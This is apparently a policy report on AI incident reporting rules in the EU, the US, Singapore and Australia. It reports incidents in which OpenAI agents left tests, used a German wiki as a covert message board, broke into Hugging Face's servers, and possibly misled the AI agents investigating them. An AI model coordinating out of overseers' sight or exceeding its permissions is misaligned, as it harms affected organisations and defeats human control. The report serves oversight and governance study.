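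Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

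The investigators also could not run the research model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could directly test how the agents would have responded to different messages.

OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover, and excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal inquiry. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it considered how its wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting. A company that can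 choose whether to be investigated has this influence even if it does not try to use it.

### What outsiders found on a German wiki

In a separate incident, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that the public can edit, as a message board. According to a timeline by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the agents began posting there on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst of edits at the start of July.

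Nobody reported any of this publicly until September. Reuters reported that researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

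A volunteer moderator was the first outsider to see the agents, three months before anyone recognised what they were. The moderator had no particular reason to think the spam was important, or to know whom to tell if it was.

The wiki researchers had the opposite problem to Hugging Face's. They could read, count and date the agents' messages without any company's help, but they had to infer who was running the agents. They were right about DseWiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers found more sites with similar traces within days. Fortune (2026) described the agents on those sites as "seemingly built by OpenAI". Only the company that ran them could confirm from its records whether they were OpenAI's.

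### Whether OpenAI had to report

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires a provider to report such incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code adds deadlines for its signatories. According to The Next Web, these are five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

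The attack on Hugging Face fits the five-day category well, since the agents broke into the company's servers and obtained some private data. It fits the Act's own definition less well, because nobody was hurt and it is debatable whether the damage amounted to serious harm to property. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the report was due by 25 July. But it is unclear when a company "knows" about an incident if one team has seen the warning signs and the people in charge of security have not.

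OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

The Act may not cover the attack, partly because it exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that was mainly responsible. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, which probably makes it hard to treat the whole event as exempt research. OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for the exemption if only unreleased models had been involved.

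The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also says providers' duties begin with a model's main training run and last for the model's whole life. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment does not give companies legal certainty. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on the idea of placing something on the market, and that lawyers disagree about how it applies to models in testing.

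The research exemption makes most sense while a test stays inside the laboratory, and the usual reason for it no longer holds once agents are on another company's servers. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission's case. However, "testing in real-world conditions" describes a planned trial better than an escape, so a court might not accept the argument.

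In the wiki incident, the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable damage, so The Next Web concludes that no reporting deadline clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), but a spokesperson would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

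A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, in which its models left a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to report as the rules require, but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

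A threshold based on harm misses events that are useful to know about because they come before the harm. Agents were organising themselves on the wiki weeks before other agents attacked Hugging Face, and a regulator that learned of it in June could have asked OpenAI whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. US state laws have a similar weakness. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their threshold.

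Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards. This would have covered the wiki. Because it would also mean many more reports, they want most to be short and would allow companies to file some periodically.

### Reports about high-risk systems

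Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as company C's screening agent.

| | Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The model's provider | The system's provider; deployers must also report what they find |
| To whom | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The national authority |
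| Deadline | Without undue delay; the Code sets fixed limits for signatories | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches of rights |
| Since when | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Little practical effect before December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply |

The reports go to different places because the Act divides supervision between national authorities and the Commission. National authorities already check products on their own markets and can visit the employer or hospital that uses a system. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they sell them across the EU, so the Commission supervises them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provision that allows some reports on models to go to national authorities too.

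This arrangement is reasonable for a single faulty product, but when an incident involves several interacting agents, it could split the record between two authorities. Suppose C's agent ran on an OpenAI model and wrongly rejected hundreds of people. C would report to its national authority, while OpenAI, if it found out that its model had contributed, would report to the AI Office. Somebody would have to notice that the two reports described the same event.

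Article 73 protects evidence better than Article 55. After an incident, a provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Article 55 has no such rule. OpenAI's repair in early July erased the agents' first message board, apparently by accident.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an indirect link between the system and the harm is enough to make an incident reportable under the draft, so a wrong medical analysis counts even if the direct cause of harm is a doctor's later decision. The draft is narrower on fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman, another law firm, infringements are reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and the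 examples include discriminatory recruitment software.

The rejected applicant's case would therefore not be reportable by itself. It might be reportable if D's checker failed to confirm degrees from several foreign universities and C's agent rejected everyone who held one. The broad view of causation could then cover D's contribution as well as C's. But a provider has to report only once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. C's rejections and D's failed lookups would each look routine, so both companies might fail to establish that link.

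Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance assumes one system and one cause. They want it to recognise that harm can come from interaction between systems and can build up over many small events. As an example of such a build-up, they cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split their plan into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, none of which would have been a clearly reportable incident by itself. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the survey by Hammond and colleagues.

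The critics are right about the draft's main assumption, though the Commission could build on the rule on indirect causes. If a doctor's later decision does not break the chain of causation, it is hard to see why another company's agent should. The Commission could say so in the final guidance without changing the law. However, guidance could not cover some of the critics' examples, such as the pricing algorithms that pushed up German petrol prices. Article 73 would not apply to them because setting petrol prices is not a high-risk use.

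### The Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, ask a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The OpenAI incidents happened before then, although the duties already applied.

MLex reported that by early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during the company's own tests, had also handed over documents voluntarily. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November it asked them how many incidents there had been, where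 they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises.

Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be a more promising approach than asking whether each event was reportable. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, so the Commission would not have to prove a particular amount of harm, though it would still have to address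 the research exemption.

A Commission order to withdraw a model from the market would have no effect on a model that was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify what else they can require, such as limits on internet access until a provider has fixed the problem.

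### Independent investigations and reports from third parties

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that, for now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. GovAI, a research organisation, says the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, and the AI companies and their victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The EU's rules also don't require an independent investigation after a report.

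In late July METR proposed a more systematic approach, in which companies would log every case of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigation of the worst cases. The Decoder reported that the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The Hugging Face inquiry provided some of this access, but only because OpenAI agreed to it. An open letter that Uuk describes calls for the EU to build its own capacity to check what providers say, since the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

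Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want a channel through which users, researchers and whistleblowers can report incidents confidentially. The wiki case is a good argument for one, because the moderator and later the Nightingale researchers saw evidence that no regulator had acted on. With a public channel, the moderator's spam might have reached somebody who could recognise what it was. An authority would need people to sort such reports, because nearly all wiki spam is ordinary spam.

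None of these proposals fully deals with an incident involving agents from more than one company. METR could trace messages to their authors because OpenAI held transcripts for almost every agent on the message board. If agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had met on DseWiki, each company could have identified only its own agents' messages. Investigators would have needed both sets of transcripts and a reliable way to put the actions in order to find out which agent first proposed an attack. Ordering the actions was already hard with one set. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

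The AI Office is probably best placed to lead such a joint investigation, because it can demand information from both providers. Its position is weaker if the agents belong to customers who built them on those providers' models. OpenAI might then have part of the record for several customers' agents, but the Act does not require it to keep those records or connect them. The customers would have the rest, and a national authority would have to identify them before it could request it.

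## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its agent projects

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI, whereas the EU has binding rules. Much of this guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops technical standards but can't fine anyone for ignoring them. Its main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress asked for such a document in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector. The framework therefore covers both an agent that books train tickets and one that screens job applicants, whereas most of the duties in the EU's AI Act depend on the agent's purpose.

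### Four functions for one organisation at a time

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups its recommendations under four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map means working out what an AI system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing and monitoring the system for those risks, and Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first and how to respond when something fails.

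The functions are divided into 72 numbered outcomes. Under GOVERN 2.1, for example, the organisation has documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risks, and its staff understand them. The outcome does not specify what the document should contain. NIST also says that the outcomes are not a checklist and that an organisation may select the ones that suit it. Two companies that truthfully say they use the framework can therefore have hardly any records in common.

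The Core does not mention AI agents, but it describes part of the problem. The people in charge of one part of a process often can't see or control the other parts, and later decisions can undermine good intentions at an earlier stage. This description is about the stages of building and using a single AI system, but it fits four companies' agents just as well. The Core's remedy is for each organisation to learn more about the setting in which its system will operate, but nobody has the job of combining what the different organisations learn.

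### What the four companies would document

In the recruitment example, C's agent rejected the applicant because D's checker had returned "not confirmed". Suppose all four companies had adopted every outcome in the framework.

The most useful outcome would probably have been MAP 2.2, under which an organisation documents the limits of what its system knows and how people may use its output. D would have had to document that "not confirmed" does not mean the degree is false. This could have prevented the rejection if someone at C had read it before setting the agent's rule.

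Several outcomes concern other companies' products. GOVERN 6 covers policies for third-party software and data, including a fallback for failures of high-risk third-party systems. MAP 4 covers identifying the risks of every component and the organisation's controls for them, and MANAGE 3 covers continued monitoring of third-party components. C would therefore list D's checker as a component, and a thorough assessment would cover what happens when a genuine degree is missing from the register. But C itself decides whether the checker is high-risk, and looking up a degree in a register doesn't seem dangerous.

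These outcomes assume that a person chose the supplier, as do the written agreements that the AI Act requires. If B's agent found C's service by itself, C would not have been on B's list of suppliers.

The framework is weaker than the AI Act on logs. Under MEASURE 2.4, the organisation should monitor the system and its components in use, and under MEASURE 2.8 it should examine risks to transparency and accountability. Neither specifies what to record or how long to keep it. C could satisfy MEASURE 2.4 with a weekly chart of how many applicants passed, which might reveal a sudden rise in rejections but would not help anyone reconstruct a particular rejection. Under MEASURE 1.1, C should also document any risk it can't measure, such as D failing to confirm genuine degrees. An investigator would at least learn from that document that C knew about the gap.

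The framework is broader than the Act on incidents. MANAGE 4.3 has an organisation tell those concerned, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. It sets no threshold of harm, so one wrongful rejection would count. If D noticed it was failing to match degrees from a renamed university, it would tell C, which could then look for the applicants it had turned away. But D may see no error to report, because its checker correctly found no exact match. MEASURE 3.3 calls for a process that lets affected people report problems and appeal, but the applicant can't appeal to C without knowing that it exists.

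| Company | What it would document | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| A, the employer | B as a supplier, and who at A is responsible for using the shortlist | That C and D took part |
| B, recruitment | C as a supplier, if a person chose it, and a fallback if C's service fails | Why C rejects particular applicants |
| C, screening | D's checker as a component, and the rule that only confirmed degrees pass | How many genuine degrees D fails to confirm |
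| D, credential checker | What "not confirmed" means and when a lookup can miss a real degree | What C does with the answer |

None of the companies would document the whole chain. GOVERN 2.3 makes senior leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk, which addresses the complaint that companies hide behind an agent's autonomy. But the applicant could face four responsible executives, each with evidence that their company's agent worked as intended. None of the framework's outcomes calls for the companies to agree on who answers for the combined result, record who authorised each delegation, or give the application a shared reference number.

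### Profiles for generative AI and for agents

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through supplements called profiles. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water.

The Generative AI Profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from confidently stated falsehoods to help with making weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions in response. The closest of the 12 to interaction risk is "value chain and component integration", which covers third-party components that a company adds without being able to trace their origin or without properly vetting the supplier. The suggested actions include contracts with suppliers and plans for incidents that involve a third party's system. The profile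 would give C a better reason to question D than the original framework does.

None of the 12 risks concerns the effects of agents acting on one another. The profile treats another company's AI as a component that an organisation buys and builds in, so it gives little guidance for cases where the other system is a counterpart with its own instructions and user. An investigator of the applicant's case needs to trace where a decision came from, but the profile, which discusses provenance at length, mostly covers the origin of text and images.

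The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, arranges its advice on agents under NIST's four functions. It treats interaction between agents as a separate source of risk, including failures that spread from one agent to the next and collusion between agents. It recommends assessing a multi-agent system as a whole as well as agent by agent. This fits the evidence from Shen and colleagues that a group can behave worse than its members.

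A company that runs every agent itself can follow the advice most easily. B could test its own agents together, but it would need two other companies to cooperate to test the chain that ends with D. The Berkeley profile also has no official status, so a company that follows it can't claim to have followed NIST.

### How far NIST's agent projects had got by December 2026

NIST began several projects on agents in quick succession. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a public request for information on how to secure AI agents. The answers were to help shape future government guidance, according to *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) by the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body that was among those that replied.

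In February CAISI launched NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme with three lines of work: voluntary guidelines that feed into industry standards, open protocols that let agents from different makers work together, and research. The research includes ways to establish an agent's identity so that agents can deal with one another securely. Of NIST's projects, this one is closest to the situation of the four companies, because its purpose is to let unfamiliar agents connect.

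The project on agent identity started in the same month with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof, how to tie each of its actions to a person's authorisation, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular act, and how to handle delegation when it acts on somebody's behalf. An investigator would ask much the same questions about the applicant. But the project concentrates on agents inside a single enterprise, which can see and control them, and the paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work.

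Starting with agents used inside companies is sensible, because many companies have not yet solved the problem there. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo, describes how employees commonly give agents their own passwords, so that logs attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, tied to whoever operates it. Companies have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent, they add, and may not be able to tell the agent from the consumer.

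The post also expresses doubts about asking a person to approve everything an agent does. People who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The record then shows human approval for every step, although nobody made a decision. An investigator relying on that record could blame the wrong person.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of them, and it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a second blog post, in late October. But in mid-November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's own page, still invited views on whether to build a demonstration at all. (NCCoE is the NIST centre that runs the project.)

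The fourth project concerns security controls, which are specific safeguards such as restricting who can open a file. NIST publishes a large catalogue of them, and an overlay is a selection from the catalogue with instructions for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including separate ones for single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page still listed both agent overlays as proposals in early December 2026. Only the predictive AI overlay had an outline.

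The words "Super Intelligence" appear in that title because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The term does not indicate how capable the systems are. NIST renamed its projects but left earlier documents unchanged.

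NIST is also revising the framework itself. According to its web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes don't concern agents, although NIST could use the revision to address agents too. The revision was still in progress in August 2026, and no new version appears to have come out since.

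| Project | Started | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Closed on 9 March; no guidelines based on it appear to be public |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Under way, apparently without a finished standard |
| Agent identity and authorisation | February 2026 | Summary of comments and two blog posts; no decision on a demonstration |
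| Security control overlays for agents | August 2025 | Proposed, without a draft for single-agent or multi-agent systems |
| Revision of the framework | July 2025 | In progress |

NIST's work on agents is also limited because most of it is security work, which aims to stop attackers and keep agents within their permissions. The overlays, for instance, are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In November NIST (2026) released another draft relevant to agents, on attacks against them. The recruitment example involved no attack. C's agent had permission to query D's checker, received an authentic answer and misread it. Good security would have let an investigator reliably identify which agents took part, but it would not have prevented the rejection.

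### Guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

NIST moved faster after the OpenAI incidents. On 16 October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and deals with interaction between agents more concretely than the framework does. OpenAI's agents had coordinated without permission, and the document advises companies to prevent this by restricting communication between agents to intended channels.

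The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. An incident can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company, and unauthorised communication with outsiders can be enough. The incident on the German wiki would therefore qualify, even though EU law may not have required OpenAI to report it. The agencies also want companies to define criteria for near misses, which a threshold based on harm would exclude.

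Other practices cover keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face reach the right people at OpenAI, but only once it knew whose agents they were. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. It is certainly written for the organisations that run the agents.

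The definition also excludes harm from agents that stay within their instructions. All four agents in the recruitment example did, so the applicant's rejection would count as neither an incident nor a near miss.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

A company does not break any federal law by ignoring the framework, but state legislatures, customers and courts can each attach legal consequences to following it.

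Texas has such a law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so our applicant could not sue under it. It would not cover her case anyway, because nobody meant to discriminate against her. Because the defence refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST could change the requirements without a vote in Texas. If NIST added linked records for interacting agents to the profile, companies that wanted the defence would have a reason to keep those records, unless they switched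 to another recognised framework.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given NIST's framework a larger role. As passed, it required companies that use AI for important decisions about people, including hiring, to run a risk management programme, and it made NIST's framework one of the standards for judging that programme. A company that followed the framework and corrected its own violations would have had a defence. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, and in 2026 moved to replace it with a narrower law. So the act is an example of how a legislature can write the framework into law, but not evidence of how well this works.

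California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, has a looser link to NIST's framework. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and explain how they take national and international standards into account. The law does not specify NIST's framework, though it is an obvious candidate. These requirements affect OpenAI but none of the four recruitment companies.

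Customers can make the guidance binding by contract. Company A could refuse to buy from B unless B follows the framework, and B could demand the same of C. The government can do this on a much larger scale. Federal agencies must already apply controls from NIST's security catalogue to their information systems and pass many of these on to contractors. An overlay for multi-agent systems could therefore matter more in practice than a revised framework, if NIST finishes it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part in the agent initiative early because it expects the resulting standards to influence procurement and the way supervisors treat banks.

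In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a well-known voluntary standard can be evidence of what that involves. *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI*, by the consultancy KPMG, similarly says that regulators and others may use another NIST document as a benchmark of diligence. If the applicant sued C, her lawyer could use MAP 4 and GOVERN 6 to argue that a careful company would have asked what "not confirmed" meant.

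C could answer that it had followed the framework, but this would not settle the matter. In a 1932 American case, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The judge, Learned Hand, held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. The same argument could apply to companies whose agents exchange requests without a shared record. For now it would be hard to win, because there is no settled standard for such records, from NIST or anyone else.

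A legal defence is more predictable than a negligence case. Since 2018, Ohio has offered one to companies that suffer a data breach despite following a recognised security standard, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A similar defence for AI agents would encourage companies to keep records. Without it, those records can work against them. If C records that genuine degrees sometimes go unconfirmed and then does nothing, that record is the best evidence against it.

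### The case for and against voluntary guidance

The Trump administration prefers guidance to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. A June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity had expressly ruled out using one of its sections to create mandatory licences for new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). However, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the June order sets up institutions that could make companies feel obliged to follow its voluntary steps.

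Guidance also has practical advantages. It can cover every kind of agent without anyone first having to decide which are high-risk. It can adapt quickly, as the October practices did, while the European Commission's guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk systems has been in draft since September 2025. Companies may also be more candid with an agency that can't punish them. Good binding rules for interaction between different companies' agents are hard to write while such interaction is still rare, and a law that fixed the contents of a log today might require the wrong things in two years.

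NIST's record weakens the argument that it can act quickly. The framework has not changed since January 2023, before companies deployed agents on any scale, and the multi-agent overlay still has no draft more than a year after NIST proposed it. The October practices came quickly because of an embarrassing attack. A gradual rise in the number of wrongly rejected applicants is unlikely to create the same urgency.

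A more common objection is that careless companies can ignore voluntary guidance. This matters especially for chains of agents, because poor logs at one company leave the record of the whole chain incomplete. If companies A, B and C keep excellent records but D keeps none, the investigation ends with a finding of "not confirmed".

The strongest reason to doubt that voluntary standards will work for records is that the companies that would have to keep them gain little from doing so. The internet's basic protocols spread without a law requiring them, and each company that adopted them benefited immediately because it could reach everyone else who used them. Protocols that let agents exchange requests will probably spread in the same way, and the AI Agent Standards Initiative is right to count on this. But a reference number that follows an application through four companies costs each of them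 a little, mainly helps the applicant or an investigator, and may expose the company that made a mistake.

This problem would largely disappear if the protocols carried the reference number by default, because companies that used them to connect would also get traceability. NIST is well placed to press for this, since it works on both protocols and identity. Otherwise someone has to insist on it, and in the recruitment example that would most likely be A, the customer that pays for the service. A has some reason to insist, because it lost a qualified engineer, but it doesn't know about the loss.

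## Singapore's and Australia's guidance on multi-agent systems

Singapore and Australia have each published non-binding guidance on multi-agent systems, while NIST has yet to draft its own. Singapore's document is general advice for companies that deploy agents, with a short part on how agents affect one another. Australia's is entirely about interaction between agents, and it sets out who can prevent each kind of failure.

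Singapore's digital minister launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by the media and telecoms regulator IMDA, at Davos in January. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA's parent ministry MDDI, presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. Reid and colleagues, who wrote the Australian report, list the January version as guidance on single agents. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies, and added a discussion of multi-agent risks that draws on earlier work by the same Australian group. Companies don't have to follow the framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

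### What Singapore asks of companies

IMDA covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and adds "agent sprawl", in which a company creates more agents than anyone keeps track of. In its example of conflict, a company's customer support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while the same company's revenue protection agent blocks the larger refunds. IMDA also warns that testing agents together is harder when one of them belongs to another organisation that won't let anyone inspect it. The discussion is little more than a page long, and most of the advice that follows is for a company managing its own agents.

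IMDA first advises companies to give each agent only the tools and data it needs, have it follow a set procedure where possible, and be able to take it offline. It prefers limits that software enforces to instructions that an agent may ignore. For example, if an agent should never delete records, the company should block the delete function rather than tell the agent not to use it.

IMDA also recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. Whether this helps depends on when the approval happens. X0PA, a recruitment software company that contributed a case study, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters. A recruiter who saw every applicant at the shortlisting stage might have noticed a qualified engineer with an unconfirmed degree, but not if company C's agent had already filtered the applicants. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule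 the agent and how quickly they decide, to check whether they are paying attention.

IMDA says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Within a company, it suggests separate duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users. Between companies, it relies on contracts. It says a company that deploys an agent should agree with its supplier who is responsible for what, and ask for features such as a log of the requests the supplier receives. If the supplier refuses, the company should consider another one or give its agent less to do.

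This rules out the excuse that an agent acted autonomously, but it does little to solve the problem of many hands. Companies A, B, C and D all deploy agents, so all four remain accountable. IMDA doesn't explain how to divide responsibility between companies that have no contract with each other, such as A and D.

The framework is more specific about traceability. Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Companies should keep these identities in one central register and record each time a person delegates authority to an agent. That authority should be limited in scope and time, the agent should generally not be able to pass it on, and nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Companies should also log each step of an agent's work, including its exchanges with other agents, and make sure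 nobody can delete records of failures.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, already does much of this with the agent that runs its payroll. Each month the HR director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and a tamper-proof log records every step. An investigator could therefore find out who authorised a particular payment.

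If B and C kept records like these, an investigator would learn which of B's agents contacted C, who had authorised it, and what C's agent answered. In some respects this is more than the EU AI Act requires, since the Act's logging rules don't mention exchanges between agents and don't apply to many agents. But IMDA sets no minimum period for keeping logs, and it doesn't ask companies to use a shared reference for the same application. It also concedes that current identity systems don't handle agents well when they act for several people or create other agents.

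### Failures inside one company

The Australian work began with companies that control all of their own agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways such agents can fail together. In one of its examples, a company's HR, IT and finance agents jointly set up each new employee. The table gives hypothetical examples of how each failure could affect that employee.

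| Failure | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The HR agent enters the wrong start date, and the other two act on it |
| Communication failure | The HR agent asks for "standard access", and the IT agent guesses what that includes |
| Monoculture collapse | All three agents run on the same model and misread the same unusual contract |
| Conformity bias | The finance agent has the right salary but drops it because the other two agree on a wrong one |
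| Deficient theory of mind | The HR agent wrongly assumes that the finance agent knows about a new bank account |
| Mixed motives | The IT agent delays creating accounts to save on licences, so the employee can't start work |

Monoculture is a particular problem for companies that use one agent to check another, because a check by a similar model is less reliable than it seems. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Reid and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

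Reid and colleagues recommended in 2025 that companies test their agents together in stages to find such failures before they do damage. A company starts with simulations, where mistakes are harmless, and gradually exposes the system to real conditions. Along the way, it compares the results with a baseline, studies data from actual use and attacks the system on purpose. No single test is reliable enough, so the company should look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. The 2026 report adds that testers should introduce faults, such as a late or corrupted answer from one agent, and see whether the others contain the problem or make it worse.

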